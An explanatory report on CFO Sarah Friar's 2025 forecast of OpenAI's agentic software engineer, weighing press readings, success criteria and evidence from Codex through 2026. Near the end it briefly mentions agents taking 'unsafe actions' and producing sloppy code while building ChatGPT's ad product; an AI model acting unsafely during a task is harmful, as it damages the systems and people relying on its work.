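# Sarah Friar's 2025 forecast of an "agentic software engineer" (A-SWE) from OpenAI

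## What Friar said, and when

In March 2025 Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told a Goldman Sachs conference in London that the company was developing a new kind of programming product called A-SWE, short for agentic software engineer. In Goldman Sachs's transcript of the talk, Friar calls it "literally an agentic software engineer that can build an app for you". She said it would also check its own work, look for bugs and write documentation. The talk reached the press in April 2025, and several outlets went further than she had, reporting that the agent would do a software engineer's whole job.

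Friar's career had mostly been in finance. When OpenAI (2024) announced her appointment on 10 June 2024, she had most recently run Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. Before that she had been finance chief at the payments company Square, and she had worked at Goldman Sachs, McKinsey and Salesforce. Kevin Weil, whose appointment as chief product officer OpenAI announced the same day, was responsible for products. So in London she was describing other people's work, some of it at second hand. She told the audience that o3, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model, ranked 175th in the world at competitive coding. A moment later she said her product team had assured her that the smaller o3-mini was already number one. It would be odd for the smaller model to rank so far above the stronger one. Her remarks on A-SWE come from the same few minutes, which is a reason not to rely too heavily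 on their exact wording.

### The terms she used

Programmers keep a program's code in a repository, which also holds the history of its changes. To change the program, an engineer edits a separate copy and submits the changes as a pull request, or PR. Colleagues read it and may ask for corrections. If they are satisfied, someone merges it into the main version. Quality assurance, or QA, means checking that software does what it should, both before and after release.

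Friar contrasted A-SWE with "Copilot", probably meaning GitHub Copilot, the best-known coding assistant at the time. A basic coding assistant answers questions about the code and suggests the next few lines as a person types. The person remains the author and accepts or rejects each suggestion.

A coding agent carries out a task in many steps, reading files, editing code, running commands, looking at the results and trying again. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, says the human's role changes from writing or overseeing each line to delegating a task and reviewing the result.

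Other companies had already released agents of this sort when Friar spoke. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had released Claude Code in February 2025. The start-up Cognition had launched Devin in March 2024 and called it the first AI software engineer, though it completed only three of 20 tasks in an independent test, according to *OpenAI Is Creating AI to Do ‘All the Things That Software Engineers* (Shibu, 2025). Friar's forecast was bold in how much she expected OpenAI's product to do.

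### From March to April

Friar spoke on stage with Dan Dees, co-head of Goldman Sachs's banking and markets business, before an audience of business leaders. The bank recorded the conversation on 5 March 2025 and released it on 11 April. Bizz Buzz's *OpenAI’s A-SWE (Agentic Software Engineer) eyes to replace human coders and testers* (2025) followed on 13 April, and Shibu's article in *Entrepreneur* on 15 April, so people usually date the forecast to April. QA Financial, a trade publication on software testing, wrongly reported that Friar had revealed the plan "this week".

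The five-week gap matters a little because OpenAI released an open-source coding agent on 16 April, as Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent*. Someone who knows only the press coverage might think Friar was promoting a launch a few days away, but she spoke six weeks before it.

Goldman Sachs warns that the transcript may differ from the recording, which is definitive. The transcript gives the product's name as "A Suite", which seems to be a mishearing of "A-SWE", since the two sound nearly the same. Press reports use A-SWE, and SWE is the industry's usual abbreviation for a software engineer. After saying the name, Friar joked that OpenAI's people are "not the best marketers", which fits a clumsy acronym much better than it fits "A Suite".

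### Five steps and three agents

Friar gave A-SWE as an example while discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she defined as the point at which AI systems can take on most of the valuable work that people do. She thought OpenAI was "getting pretty close", and said that Sam Altman, its chief executive, would call AGI imminent.

Friar's account in London closely followed OpenAI's existing five-level scale, with dates added. PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that the company showed staff the scale on 9 July 2024. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) listed the definitions of the levels.

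| Step | OpenAI's definition, July 2024 | Friar's account, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | AI with conversational language | 2023: answers in real time |
| Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | 2024: models that think for longer |
| Agents | Systems that can take actions | 2025: AI that works independently for a user |
| Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Next: AI that extends human knowledge |
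| Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | Longer term: "agentic organizations" |

In the 2024 scale, as PYMNTS reported it, an agent could spend several days acting on a user's behalf. Friar did not say how long A-SWE could work on a task. That is a serious omission for a coding agent, because a system that can manage a twenty-minute repair may be useless on a job that takes a week.

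Friar called 2025 "the year of agents" and named three. Deep Research searches the web and writes a long report. Operator uses websites to do errands such as booking a flight or a dinner. Both were already on sale; Shibu dates Operator to January 2025 and Deep Research to a month later. Friar contradicted herself about the third, A-SWE. She assured the audience that none of this was vapourware (products that companies advertise but never ship) and that OpenAI had "three things working today", but a few sentences later she introduced A-SWE as "the third that is coming".

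Goldman Sachs's own article about the talk got the matter wrong. It listed agents that build software among the examples "that already exist", then, in the same paragraph, quoted Friar on what the agentic software engineer "will" do, although she had used the present tense.

Friar's two phrases could both be true if A-SWE was running inside OpenAI in March but not yet on sale, though this is a guess. She used "working today" for all three products together and "coming" for A-SWE in particular, so "coming" is the better guide to its status. It is also the only one of the two that can be judged as a forecast. She gave no release date beyond "coming" and no price, though the press reported a figure of $10,000 a month.

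### The passage, clause by clause

Friar's first promise was that A-SWE could build an app. She did not specify how simple or complex the app would be, and the word covers both a page that converts currencies and the system that runs a bank's accounts. On the easiest interpretation, a very simple app would fulfill the promise. The promise also describes building an app from scratch, whereas engineers spend much of their time changing existing programs.

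Friar comes closer to that daily work in the next clause, where she says A-SWE could be handed "a PR that you would give to any other engineer" and would then build it. Taken literally, this is muddled, because a pull request is normally what an engineer submits at the end of the work. She probably meant an assigned task, such as a written request for a feature or repair that leads to a pull request. She may also have been thinking of a PRD, or product requirements document, which managers do give to engineers to build. In either case, a person decides what the work is and passes it to the agent. Still, she sets a higher standard by comparing A-SWE to "any other engineer". She describes it as a member of the team that receives ordinary assignments, and she doesn't suggest that people would pick out easy ones for it.

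Friar then turned to "all the things that software engineers hate to do". A-SWE would do "its own quality assurance, its own bug testing and bug bashing". A bug bash is a session in which a team tries to break a product before customers use it. The word "own" limits her promise to an agent that tests what it has written, which is less than taking over a company's whole testing operation. She did not say whether a person would check the work afterwards.

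Friar mentioned documentation last, the written explanation of how a program works and how to use it, among the "things you can never get software engineers to do". She was joking, but the remark reflects her pitch that the agent would take on work that tends to go undone.

Friar's list leaves out much of an engineer's job, including deciding what to build, reviewing colleagues' code, and restoring a service after it fails. She was talking for a few minutes to a general business audience, so the omissions may mean nothing. Still, her list does not support the claim that the agent would do everything an engineer does.

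She ended with the benefit to the customer: "suddenly you can force multiply your software engineering workforce." In military usage, a force multiplier makes a given body of troops more effective, so the natural reading is that the customer still has engineers and gets more out of them.

### How "not just augmenting" became replacing

The larger claim came from Friar's comparison of A-SWE with Copilot. She said A-SWE was "not just augmenting the current software engineers in your workforce". Read literally, this means that A-SWE augments engineers and also does something more, which journalists mostly interpreted as replacing them.

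PYMNTS's *OpenAI Developing AI Agent to Replace Software Engineers, CFO Says* described the agent as doing "all the work of software engineers". Shibu wrote that it "does all of their duties for them", and QA Financial that it was "aimed at replacing software engineers entirely". Friar did not use the word "replacement" anywhere in the passage. PYMNTS and Shibu also quoted her line about multiplying the workforce, but neither noted that it fits badly with replacing it. DevX's *OpenAI unveils A-SWE, an AI agent for software development* misquoted her, changing "agentic" software engineer to "autonomous" software engineer.

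The journalists had some grounds for their reading. Friar's next words after the Copilot comparison were "But instead", which present A-SWE as an alternative to helping engineers. And "force multiply" is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company could multiply its workforce by adding artificial engineers that each do a complete job. Friar also used the phrase loosely. Earlier in the talk, she said OpenAI's programming interface lets the company "force multiply out to enterprises and developers", where it seems to mean little more than reaching a lot of customers.

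Better evidence comes from a blog post that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published on 9 February 2025, a month before the London talk. He described a software engineering agent that OpenAI expected to be particularly important. It would eventually do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company could do, on tasks of up to a couple of days. It would need "lots of human supervision and direction" and would be "surprisingly bad" at some things. He invited readers to think of it as a fairly junior colleague, then to imagine a thousand or a million of them. Friar's A-SWE is very likely the same project, described without the caveats. If so, OpenAI's leadership expected an agent that would take over a great many tasks while engineers still directed it.

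Friar's best story about an agent that day also left people a role in building on its work. A banker had told her that a Deep Research report was much better than the work of his own team of 21. He wished he had run the report first, so that the team could have used it to develop their ideas.

Bizz Buzz reached a similar view at the time. Despite its headline, it judged A-SWE more likely to boost engineers' output than to replace them entirely, chiefly because language models still produced false statements that sounded confident and complex software would need human oversight. It cited the doubts of "many experts" but named none. The people named in Shibu's article were executives, and they were not responding to Friar. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted in March that AI could write "essentially all of the code" within a year. Mark Zuckerberg had said in January that Meta was working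 on an AI that could write code as well as a mid-level engineer. Altman had conceded that "maybe we do need less software engineers" at some point. Alongside these remarks, Friar's was easy to interpret as another announcement that the profession was finished.

She has since rejected that idea outright. *OpenAI CFO：当AI让一切“经验”贬值，什么才是企业的稀缺品？* (赵, in Chinese) reports a podcast interview of 10 September 2026 in which Friar called the death of the developer greatly exaggerated and said there were many more developers than two years earlier. She asked why a company that pays an engineer $250,000 a year would not pay for a tool costing $12,000 a year if it got the output of three engineers. In her example the company still pays the engineer, but the interview is only weak evidence of what she meant in London, because by then she had eighteen months of experience with customers.

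## What would count as the forecast coming true

Nobody can judge Friar's forecast right or wrong as stated, because she gave no release date, success rate or price, and did not say how much supervision the agent would need. Anyone judging it has to set those criteria themselves, and the verdict will depend on how strict they are.

The two readings of the forecast differ most on supervision. On the task reading, the forecast means that the agent can do each kind of task Friar named while people direct and check it. An engineer may assign the work, answer questions, review the result and send it back for correction. If the engineer has to rewrite the code, the agent has only assisted. On the whole-job reading, the agent can fill an engineer's post with no engineer directing or checking it, although somebody still tells it what the business wants, as they would any employee. PYMNTS and other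 outlets attributed this whole-job claim to Friar.

### What OpenAI may have meant

Altman's blog post *Three Observations* is the nearest thing to a specification. It describes a fairly junior agent that needs close supervision. Unlike Friar, Altman limited the work to tasks of up to a couple of days, and he said the agent would "not have the biggest new ideas". An agent that needs so much supervision would fail the whole-job reading. Altman set no deadline either.

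A supervised agent could still lead to job losses. BGR, a technology news site, noted that Altman had not said the agent would take a human's job, but added that he might as well have. If one engineer can direct many such agents, a company may need fewer engineers, even though no agent could do an engineer's job alone.

Price should not be a condition, because a cheaper product that did what Friar described would still fulfil her forecast. On 5 March 2025, the day of her talk, The Information reported that OpenAI planned to charge $10,000 a month for a software development agent, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Plots Charging $20,000 a Month For PhD-Level Agents*. That is $120,000 a year, which invites comparison with a salary, and ten times the price of the tool in Friar's 2026 example. OpenAI had apparently not settled on the figure, since Windows Central's *$20,000/month for OpenAI’s specialized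 AI agents with "PhD-level" intelligence?* described the company as still discussing what it "could charge".

Accounts differ on whether this agent was meant to replace programmers or assist them. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly prepares to launch AI agents with monthly fees* described OpenAI's planned agents as direct replacements for highly paid specialists, but in the next sentence called the developer agents "coding assistants for experienced programmers".

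Journalists at The Information disagreed in much the same way in two other articles about a coding agent at OpenAI, which may have been A-SWE. Amir Efrati and Stephanie Palazzolo wrote that the company was working on AI "to help senior software engineers handle more complex programming tasks". A day later, Jon Victor called it an agent "to automate the work of a senior software engineer". Victor doubted that OpenAI could do this soon, because the internet is full of code to train on but holds little about how senior engineers turn a manager's broad idea, such as changing how an app collects user data, into a finished project. Friar's list does not include that work, but an agent would have to do it for the forecast to come true on the whole-job reading.

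On this evidence, the task reading is the fairer test of what OpenAI expected. The whole-job reading tests what the press reported.

### Conditions for six claims

Friar counted A-SWE among the agents of 2025, so the end of that year is a reasonable deadline for its release. She gave no date by which the agent would have the abilities she forecast. A judge can therefore assess its abilities as of late 2026, and call the forecast late if the agent gained them well after its release.

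The success rate needs more care, because a small change in it can reverse the verdict. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research group METR, measured the length of tasks by how long skilled people need to complete them. The tasks that AI models completed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they completed 50% of the time. By that ratio, a model that completes half of all eight-hour tasks would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of 80 minutes to two hours. METR had too little data to measure task length at a 95% success rate, which is closer to what an employer would want from an agent whose work nobody checks.

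For the task reading, the threshold in the table is success more than half the time. That is lenient and somewhat arbitrary, but a reviewer is there to catch the failures. For the whole-job reading, the standard is the performance of a competent human engineer.

| Claim | Passes on the task reading if | Passes on the whole-job reading if | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product ships | By the end of 2025 OpenAI sells an agent, under any name, that takes a task and returns finished work | Customers can also run it with no engineer in charge | Release notes and terms of use |
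| It builds an app | It turns a written description into a working app that stores data and serves several users, with some correction from a person | It also puts the app into service and keeps it running | Trials on apps chosen in advance; records of apps with real users |
| It completes assigned changes | Reviewers would merge more than half of its changes on ordinary assignments of up to a day's work, after at most one round of comments | It handles everything an engineer would receive, as reliably as an engineer, with nobody reading the code | Blind review alongside human changes; counts of later fixes |
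| It does QA and bug testing | It tests its own changes, then finds and repairs most of the faults | It does so as well as an engineer, including for faults that nobody has described | Hidden tests; faults that testers plant in the code |
| It writes documentation | Its drafts are accurate after light editing | It keeps the documentation correct as the program changes, without a reminder | Newcomers following the instructions; comparison with the code |
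| It goes beyond augmenting engineers | People hand over whole tasks and do something else meanwhile | Companies fill engineers' posts with it | Logs of how long it works without help; staffing of teams that use it |

Friar's claim that A-SWE could make assigned changes should carry the most weight, because such changes make up most of the daily work and because she compared A-SWE with "any other engineer" when she made that claim. Bad documentation would be a smaller failure.

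Staffing is the hardest evidence to interpret. A company can dismiss engineers for reasons unrelated to AI, and a company whose engineers start producing three times as much may hire more. A product that a company has run and changed for months with no engineer on hand would be more convincing.

Passing its own tests is poor evidence that an agent can do QA. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents develop software in stages, work that passed the agent's own tests at the end of a stage passed hidden tests only 52.7% of the time.

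### An agent that is right nine times in ten

The two readings can give very different results. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent gets 90% of its changes right, and that each change succeeds or fails independently. The chance that it gets ten in a row right is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%.

An agent that gets nine changes out of ten right on average is very useful if an engineer reviews its work and sends back the faulty ones. Without a reviewer, there is a 65% chance that at least one faulty change in a batch of ten goes into the product. The same agent could therefore easily meet the forecast on the task reading but fail to meet it on the whole-job reading. To have a 90% chance of making ten clean changes, it would have to get about 99% of its changes right.

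The assumption of independence is doubtful. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed a similar model for single tasks. In it, an agent runs the same risk of failing for each minute the task would take a human, so its success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer. If it completes half of all one-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of two-hour tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes Ord's newer view that the risk tends to "systematically decline as the task goes on", but argues that success rates across many different tasks cannot settle the question. If tasks differ in difficulty, the average risk will seem to fall even when it stays constant within every task.

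Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested the independence assumption directly in *APIFlow-Bench* by linking up to 20 jobs that an agent performs through business software. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the jobs when given them one at a time. If success on each job were independent, it would complete a chain of 20 about 35% of the time, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the gap arises because the grading did not check every intermediate step. The rest is probably because a model that succeeds at the early jobs in a given setting tends to succeed at the later ones too.

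Dependence can also make failure more likely. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave agents 20 successive requests on the same code. Requests failed about twice as often when the starting code contained an unrepaired failure as when it was clean. So the true figure for the invented agent could be above or below 35%, depending partly on whether anyone catches its mistakes.

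A more basic objection is that human engineers make mistakes too. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) found potential breaking changes (those that could stop other code from working) in 7.40% of human patches and 3.45% of agents' patches, though the agents may have had easier work.

*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 212 real changes that contained a defect which a later change repaired, typically about three months afterwards. In one case, a contributor to Pytest, a popular testing tool, changed how it recognises a self-contained Python installation, and reviewers approved the change. But installations made with conda, another common tool, lacked the file that Pytest now looked for, so Pytest was collecting tests from other people's packages. The problem came to light 23 days after the change was approved and was repaired two days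 later.

Employers expect an engineer to notice when something has gone wrong and fix it, but they don't expect ten perfect changes in a row. So a better test of the whole-job reading is whether the agent finds and repairs its own failures.

Finding defects and repairing them need separate tests. When Patel and colleagues described the defect to the agents, the agents resolved 91.2% of cases on average. Without the description, they completed the original task and avoided the defect in only 14.8%. The human contributor had missed the defect in every case, so the low figure does not show that agents are worse than people. The gap between the two figures suggests that agents find it much harder to notice a problem than to fix one that somebody has explained. Agents can also fail at repair. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that agents almost always checked their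 work, but when a check correctly exposed an error, they repaired it only about half the time.

Cuadron and Gupta offer three criteria that fit the two readings well. An agent that people can leave alone should be able to tell its wrong work from its correct work, repair a mistake in one round when told only that something failed, and do both without a supervisor. The whole-job reading requires all three, but the task reading requires only the ability to repair, since a reviewer can tell the agent that its work is wrong.

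### Common mistakes in judging

OpenAI's release of Codex in 2025 is evidence about the first row of the table, but not much evidence about the others. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes the Codex launch post and documentation as "product records rather than controlled comparative evidence". These records show what OpenAI sold and how customers could use it, but not how often Codex's work was good.

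AI can write most of the code while doing a much smaller share of an engineer's job. LeadDev's *OpenAI says “there are easily 1,000x engineers now”* (2026) reported that Codex generated over 90% of the code for its own application. It also listed work that remained, including checking that a feature is valuable to users and reviewing its security. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that writing code takes up a third of an engineer's week. An agent that writes 90% of the code would take over at most 30% of the job, and someone would have to spend part of the time saved reading what it wrote.

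Judges also tend to assume that code is fit to merge if it passes its tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) tested this assumption with four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project. They reviewed 296 changes by AI agents without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Some broke other code or failed to fix the problem, while others were just badly written.

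The adjustment was necessary because the maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human changes that their projects had merged, so it would be unfair to hold an agent to 100%. The agents also had only one attempt and could not respond to comments as a human contributor would, and the newest model dated from 2025. METR's figure is therefore a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026, but it is good evidence that tests and reviewers measure different things.

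Tests can also be unfair to the agent. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, were broken. Some tests rejected correct work because they required details that weren't in the instructions, and others accepted incomplete fixes.

Records of real merges avoid artificial tests but can be hard to interpret. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites one finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no record of human review, so a merge may not mean that anyone approved the code. It cites another that only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests were clear failures by the agent. The study itself compares how often agents' and people's merged changes needed a follow-up fix, which is closer to what an employer would want to know.

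## Codex checked against each task she named

OpenAI has never named a product A-SWE. Within eleven weeks of Friar's talk, it released Codex, first as a command-line tool on 16 April 2025 and then as a cloud agent inside ChatGPT on 16 May. Codex does the kind of work she described and came out in the year she had implied. But OpenAI does not seem to have said publicly that A-SWE became Codex, so the link is an inference.

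It is fairly safe to assume that Codex is the A-SWE Friar forecast. Gergely (2026) spoke to three people at OpenAI for *How Codex is built* and reported that in autumn 2024 the company made an "aSWE", or autonomous software engineer, a top-line goal for 2025. It brought in people who had worked on earlier prototypes, and two teams built the two forms of Codex. The introduction to Latent Space's *ChatGPT Codex*, a launch-day podcast with two of the product's makers, calls Codex OpenAI's first cloud-hosted A-SWE. DevX misquoted Friar as saying "autonomous", but that may have been the usual word inside OpenAI. Gergely adds that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wanted an autonomous engineer working alongside teams, which sounds more like Friar's force multiplier than a replacement.

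The cloud product barely existed when she spoke. As retold in BestHub's *Inside OpenAI*, Calvin French-Owen, who spent his last three months at OpenAI on the launch, recalled that a very small team took it from concept to production in seven weeks. Counting back from the 16 May launch puts the start around 28 March, more than three weeks after the London talk. In those seven weeks, the team built the system that runs the agent's isolated environments, tuned a model for editing code and designed a new interface.

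Friar's claim that A-SWE was "working today" could still have been true of an older agent, which she may have had in mind. According to 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), a Chinese summary of a long investigation by the technology publication Every, Thibault Sottiaux began work on a coding agent in December 2024. Sottiaux, who later ran Codex, wanted to speed up OpenAI's own research, and the company's researchers came to use the agent every day.

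### How the first version handled a task

According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), a user typed a task into ChatGPT and clicked "Code". Codex then started a separate environment in OpenAI's cloud with a copy of the repository and any supporting software the user's set-up script installed. OpenAI at first cut off internet access while the agent worked, but began offering access as an option in June.

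Codex looked through the files, including any called AGENTS.md, where a team can leave instructions such as which tests to run. It edited the code, ran the tests and tried again if they failed. OpenAI had trained its model, a version of o3 called codex-1, to keep doing this until the tests passed.

When it finished a task, Codex saved its changes inside the environment and gave the user a summary that cited the logs and test results. The user could check these citations to confirm that a test had run, then ask for revisions or open a pull request. A task usually took between 1 and 30 minutes. Codex's makers told Latent Space that the average was well below 30 minutes and that the system stopped any task after an hour.

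The ability to run code matters for Friar's comparison with Copilot. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote on launch day that GitHub's Copilot Workspace could also turn a prompt into a pull request, but a person still had to help run the code. Codex, he wrote, could build the program and run its tests in a loop.

OpenAI's claims in May were more modest than Friar's in March. The company reported that its engineers mostly used Codex for "repetitive, well-scoped tasks" such as renaming things and writing tests, though they also found it useful for fixing bugs and drafting documentation. It told customers that they had to review all of the agent's code by hand before using it. Users could not correct the agent while it was working.

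Codex's testing also depended heavily on the set-up. When one of Latent Space's hosts tried it on a Ruby program, Codex could not work out how to run the testing tool, so it only checked that the file's syntax was valid. Many developers outside OpenAI had similar trouble. 机器之心 reports that they had to spend hours recreating their own computer's software and permissions in the cloud, and that each follow-up question started a new cloud machine. OpenAI's engineers all worked in a standard environment, so they had not noticed how much set-up work everyone else had to do.

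### What later versions added

In summer 2025 Sottiaux took over and moved the effort back to the user's computer. His team rewrote the agent so that the same core could run in a terminal, a code editor, a desktop app or the cloud. Another team sat with working programmers, watched where the model went wrong and turned its mistakes into training tasks. Brockman's explanation was that OpenAI's models did well in programming contests but had no exposure to messy codebases. In London, Friar had cited a contest ranking as evidence of coding ability, so it showed less about A-SWE than her audience might have thought.

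Codex's working sessions grew longer. In September 2025, outside testers got the new GPT-5-Codex model to work for 35 minutes without stopping, though only with careful prompting, according to Every's *OpenAI’s Codex Is Now a Claude Code Competitor* (2025). By February 2026, one team inside OpenAI regularly saw Codex work on a single task for more than six hours, often overnight.

OpenAI also trained a separate model to review code, which runs automatically whenever an engineer marks a pull request as ready. Sottiaux told Gergely that about nine in ten of its comments point out a valid issue, which he considered as good as human reviewers or slightly better. That figure measures false alarms but not how many faults the model misses, which a company would need to know before replacing human reviewers.

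Sottiaux has since gone further, calling the review models superhuman on both correctness and security in an interview reported by 龙 in *Codex主管Tibo：“清晰的意图表达、架构品味与系统把控力”是AI时代最不可替代的*. An automatic security scan now checks every pull request at OpenAI and blocks any it flags. He still wanted people to discuss what a change is for and whether it is worth making.

A related tool, Codex Security, looks for weaknesses that attackers could exploit. It tests each suspected flaw in an isolated environment before proposing a fix. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that the tool had scanned 1.2 million saved code changes in 30 days and found nearly 800 critical vulnerabilities, according to the encyclopedia article *OpenAI Codex (AI agent)*. The scanned projects included Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser.

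In July 2026 Codex's desktop app became the new ChatGPT desktop app. The same agent now runs in the cloud as ChatGPT Work, which does office tasks as well as programming. Sottiaux said the main difficulty of the merger was making the agent efficient enough to include in the $20-a-month Plus subscription.

OpenAI has sold Codex through ordinary ChatGPT plans, starting with Pro, Business and Enterprise in May 2025 and adding Plus on 3 June. Plus costs $20 a month, one five-hundredth of the $10,000 a month that The Information had reported for a software agent. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the plans limit usage and OpenAI said at launch that it would charge for more.

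### A product with no hand-written code

The fullest account of Codex doing everything on Friar's list is *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), which describes an experiment at OpenAI. In late August 2025, a team started a new product in an empty repository, under a rule that nobody would write code by hand. Five months later the repository held about a million lines, and Codex had written all of them, including the tests and documentation. Three engineers directed the work at first and seven by the end, and the team merged roughly 1,500 pull requests.

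Hundreds of OpenAI employees had used the product by then, and some outsiders were testing it. Lopopolo does not say what the product does, so it is hard to judge how difficult it was to build. He estimates that the work took a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand, but he gives no comparison to support this.

Progress was slow at first. Lopopolo attributes this more to the environment than to the model, because Codex lacked the tools and structure it needed to work towards a large goal. So the engineers broke goals into small pieces. When Codex failed at one, they worked out what it was missing and had it build that too.

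The engineers could not have read all the code Codex produced. The team averaged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, and a million lines over 1,500 pull requests is nearly 670 lines each, so each engineer would have had to read over 2,300 lines a day. Instead, Codex reviewed its own changes, requested reviews from other agents and revised the code until those reviews contained no more objections. Engineers could read pull requests but did not have to. Nine months earlier, OpenAI had called human review of all agent-written code essential.

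#### Testing the app

With code arriving at this rate, the bottleneck became the time people had for QA. Codex had no way to open the app and press a button to see whether it worked, as an engineer could. The team changed the app so that Codex could start a separate copy for each change. They then connected Codex to the controls of a Chrome browser so it could click through the app, take screenshots and inspect the page. They also gave it the app's logs and performance measurements, so an engineer could set a target, such as a start-up time below 800 milliseconds, and Codex could measure whether it had met it.

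Eventually Codex could handle a bug from start to finish after a single prompt. It reproduced the bug, recorded a video of it, wrote a fix, checked the fix by using the app, and recorded a second video. It then opened a pull request, answered comments, dealt with any build failures and merged the change, involving a person only when judgement was needed.

This is close to what Friar promised, except that the sequence starts with a bug somebody has already reported, while a bug bash is a search for unknown bugs. Patel and colleagues found that agents were far worse at avoiding a defect nobody had mentioned than at repairing one that had been described to them.

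#### Documentation and Fridays

The team first put all its guidance for Codex in one big AGENTS.md file. The file left less room for the task and soon filled with outdated rules. It was replaced with a file of about 100 lines that works as a table of contents for a folder of documentation. Automatic checks confirm that the folder is current and properly linked. A "doc-gardening" agent also regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code and opens pull requests to correct them.

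Friar had joked that nobody can get engineers to write documentation. This team had a strong reason to want documentation, because Codex has no access to decisions made in a chat or meeting unless someone records them in the repository.

The code also deteriorated because Codex copies the patterns it finds in a repository, including bad ones. For a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", but they could not keep up. They then wrote down their preferences as firm rules and had agents regularly search for violations and propose corrections, most of which a person could approve in under a minute.

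Lopopolo warns that the agent's ability to build a feature from start to finish depends on this repository's particular tools and "should not be assumed to generalize without similar investment". He also admits that nobody knows how well a codebase of this kind will hold together over several years.

Starting with an empty repository was also a considerable advantage. Alexander Embiricos, then on Codex's product team, told Latent Space in 2025 about an engineer who had quickly built a new system with AI tools and then had to move it into ChatGPT's large, older codebase. There, the engineer produced changes much more slowly, even though the tools were still improving. Models have improved a great deal since then, but most engineers are employed to work on existing code.

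### Advertising in ChatGPT

The experiment's product was an internal trial version, but a later project had paying customers. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reported that Brian Yang, an engineer at OpenAI, told the conference on 17 November 2026 how the company had built its ChatGPT advertising product with Codex agents and no human-written code.

According to its title, the talk offered lessons from building "a $100M product in six weeks". In the abstract on the website of QCon San Francisco (2026), Yang describes using Codex from the first day and "scaling" the product to more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue (current sales projected over a year) in under six weeks. So the six weeks may refer to the growth in sales rather than the programming. Either way, the revenue is poor evidence of Codex's skill, because advertisers were paying to reach ChatGPT's very large audience.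 It does show that OpenAI trusted agent-written code with a business of that size.

In Yang's abstract, people set the intent, architecture and constraints and make release decisions, while agents write code, check it and try again. The team used several layers of tests and reviewed pull requests in batches. Yang also told the audience about agents' sloppy code and unsafe actions, and recommended adopting agents gradually.

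### The verdict on each task

Almost all of this evidence comes from OpenAI or from people describing their own work there. They know the tool well and had a strong incentive to choose successful projects, so their accounts are a poor guide to how often Codex fails. The verdicts below apply only to the task reading.

**Codex can build an app.** Besides the two large projects, four OpenAI engineers used Codex to build the Android version of the company's Sora app in 28 days, according to Every's *OpenAI Gave Us a Glimpse Into Their AI Coding Playbook* (2025). One of them broke a wrist partway through and continued by dictating instructions. Outside the company, Willison (2026), working from a phone, had Codex with the newer GPT-6 Astra model build a small web app for viewing and editing files. That job was much easier, but it didn't need a team of engineers to prepare for it.

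**Codex can handle documentation, with a reservation about accuracy.** It wrote all the documentation for a million-line product, and a scheduled agent looked for outdated passages. The scheduled checks also meet part of the stricter whole-job standard, because nobody had to remember to ask for them. But Lopopolo gives no count of the errors that remained, and Codex itself was the main user of the documents. Having a newcomer try to follow them would be a better test.

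**Codex partly does QA and bug testing.** It has tested its own changes since May 2025, and with the right equipment it can use an app much as a human tester would. Codex Security and the review model also find faults that nobody has reported. OpenAI has published how many vulnerabilities it found but not an estimate of how many it missed, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Codex catches most of them, which it would have to do to pass this task fully.

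**Codex can probably complete assigned changes, but OpenAI's evidence cannot show this.** This is the most important claim. The team merged 1,500 pull requests, but Lopopolo does not report how many attempts it abandoned. The repository also had few barriers to merging, because the team found it easier to correct mistakes afterwards. A reviewer on an older product, where a bad change does more harm, might have rejected many of the same pull requests. Settling the question would require success rates on ordinary assignments, measured by people who did not build the agent.

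## How much of an engineer's job coding agents do in late 2026

Coding agents write most of the code at the leading AI companies, but at OpenAI they finish fewer than half of two-to-eight-hour assignments without help. On that evidence, they cannot yet fill an engineer's post without direction or checking, as the whole-job reading of Friar's forecast requires. The size of the shortfall is harder to judge because each company measures it differently.

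### Work that agents finish without help

The most detailed figures cover tasks that OpenAI's own researchers handed to coding agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimated that in October agents completed without human intervention 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35% over the same period. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including the people who build its infrastructure, so much of this work is probably ordinary software engineering.

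According to the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had done what the researcher asked, and grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need. It dropped tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This may overstate the agents' success rate, since a task with a clear outcome is probably easier to get right. OpenAI updated the method for November, so some details may have changed.

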